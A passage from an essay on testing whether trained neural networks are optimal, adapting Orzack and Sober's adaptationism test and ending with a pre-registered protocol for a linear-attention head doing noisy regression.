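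In such cases the account predicts a set of solutions, and a modeller could be tempted to add any unexpected result to the set. To prevent this, the modeller should list the solutions in advance and accept a new one only if its loss is as low as theirs. For example, in the hidden process that never stays in the same state, either of the two heads could attend to the tokens an even number of steps back. Both of the resulting arrangements separate even steps from odd ones, so the account still rules out the many arrangements that don't.

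Equally good solutions may differ on inputs that did not appear in training. Two networks that multiply all four-digit numbers perfectly could give different answers for five-digit numbers, and an explanation based on four-digit numbers predicts neither answer.

### Testing many cases

Even if every published test is sound, researchers may publish mainly the tasks where an optimality account works, as critics suspected of studies on people. In research on networks, the choice of tasks can favour either success or failure. Theorists often choose linear regression because they can solve it. Bai and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because it was the simplest version that ordinary training failed to learn but their alternative method learned. Counting published successes and failures would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often networks are optimal.

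Biologists faced the same problem with natural selection. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) proposed collecting many comparable cases to test whether selection usually makes traits optimal. They distinguish the weaker claim that selection was an important cause of a trait from the stronger claim that selection alone explains the trait and that the trait is the best available. A trend in the predicted direction supports only the weaker claim. For the shared-weight networks of Bordelon and colleagues, the predicted losses with one, two and three layers were 0.50, 0.375 and 0.3125. Measured losses of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.42 would have shown that depth helps, but not that the networks were optimal.

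Orzack and Sober require a model's predicted numbers to match the observed ones, by a standard the researcher sets beforehand. They describe one set of data on wasp sex ratios in which two biologists found that a model's predictions "are met with incredible precision", while a third saw "a great deal of scatter".

They also require each individual to fit the prediction. A model of digger wasps predicted how often a female should dig her own nest rather than enter another's. In New Hampshire, the predicted mix matched the observed one, and individual females didn't differ significantly from one another. In Michigan, the model failed. For neural networks, the individuals are networks trained from different random seeds. If the best answer is 0.33, and half the networks answer 0.23 and the other half 0.43, the average is 0.33 but none of the networks is optimal.

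Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that made both checks. They thought 40 or 50 such studies might be enough to test the general claim, and that 45 successes out of 50 would support it. If a test failed, a researcher could propose a new constraint, but only with some independent reason for it.

*Testing Adaptationism* (Brandon and Rausher 2017, first published in 1996), a comment on the proposal, calls both the hypothesis and the method "seriously flawed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose article Orzack co-wrote, Brandon and Rausher object that how important selection is and whether a trait is optimal are separate questions, so optimality models are the wrong tool for answering the first. This objection matters less for neural networks, where the question is whether the network is optimal.

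The article also reports a worry from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith about Orzack and Sober's test, which compares a model containing only selection with models that add other influences. More complex models usually fit better whether or not they are true. The same problem arises when a zero-parameter prediction competes with a formula that has three fitted constants, so researchers should compare the two on data not used to develop either.

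Other critics doubt that biologists need the test. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists seldom claim selection is the only important influence, and often use an optimality model only to represent selection's role. A researcher could similarly use an optimal network to describe what training favours, without claiming that any real network reaches that optimum.

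It is also hard to define the population of traits and to decide which traits count as separate cases. Orzack and Sober counted three related behaviours of one wasp species as a single case. Network researchers can avoid part of this problem because they can define the population themselves. A program could randomly choose the number of inputs, examples, layers and heads, and the amount of noise. The researchers would derive or bound the optimum for fifty such combinations, publish the list, train the networks and report every result. If 45 passed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of that population that would pass would run from about 78 to 97 per cent.

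That share would apply only to the tasks and architectures the program can sample, not to language models. The cases also wouldn't be fully independent if they used the same optimiser, since one badly chosen learning rate could cause many failures. The program should therefore vary the training settings too.

### A protocol for one case

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a linear-attention head is optimal on noisy regression, with 10 inputs, 20 examples and a noise variance of 9. The inputs and coefficients have variance 1, as before. The researcher would do the following:

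1. Write down the architecture, number format, training data, full objective, optimiser and length of training, and commit to twenty seeds.
2. Derive the optimum. The noise raises the denominator of the best multiplier from 31 to 40, so the multiplier is 1/40 and the expected squared error is 5.00, not counting the noise in the answer itself.
3. Name a rival. One possibility is that the head learns regression but makes no allowance for noise, which gives a multiplier of 1/31 and an error of 5.42.
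4. Find a test where the two disagree about something other than the training loss. If the weights stay fixed and the researcher removes the noise from the prompts, the optimal head's error should be 3.88 and the rival's 3.55.
5. Define failure. A network fails if its error is above 5.05 with noise, or outside the range from 3.69 to 4.14 without it. The account fails if more than two of the twenty networks do.

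The fourth step matters because the loss changes very little near the optimum. Any multiplier between 0.0225 and 0.0275 keeps the error at or below 5.05, which is only 1 per cent above the minimum. Those two multipliers give the range for noiseless prompts. The optimal head should also do worse than its rival on the easier, noiseless prompts, which few people would guess without the derivation.

Measuring both the gap and the behaviour also narrows down which assumption failed.

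| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as predicted | The account survives | The prediction was too loose to identify the optimum |
| Other behaviour | The derivation is wrong or missed an equally good solution | Training missed the optimum, so the network isn't optimal |

After a failure, the researcher may correct a mistake that someone can verify without looking at the network's answers, such as code that divides by the number of examples when the derivation does not. The researcher may also train for longer, but must report the first result as a failure and use twenty new seeds for the second attempt. If the networks' multipliers are close to 1/35, the researcher cannot explain this by supposing that the noise variance was 4, because the experiment set it to 9.
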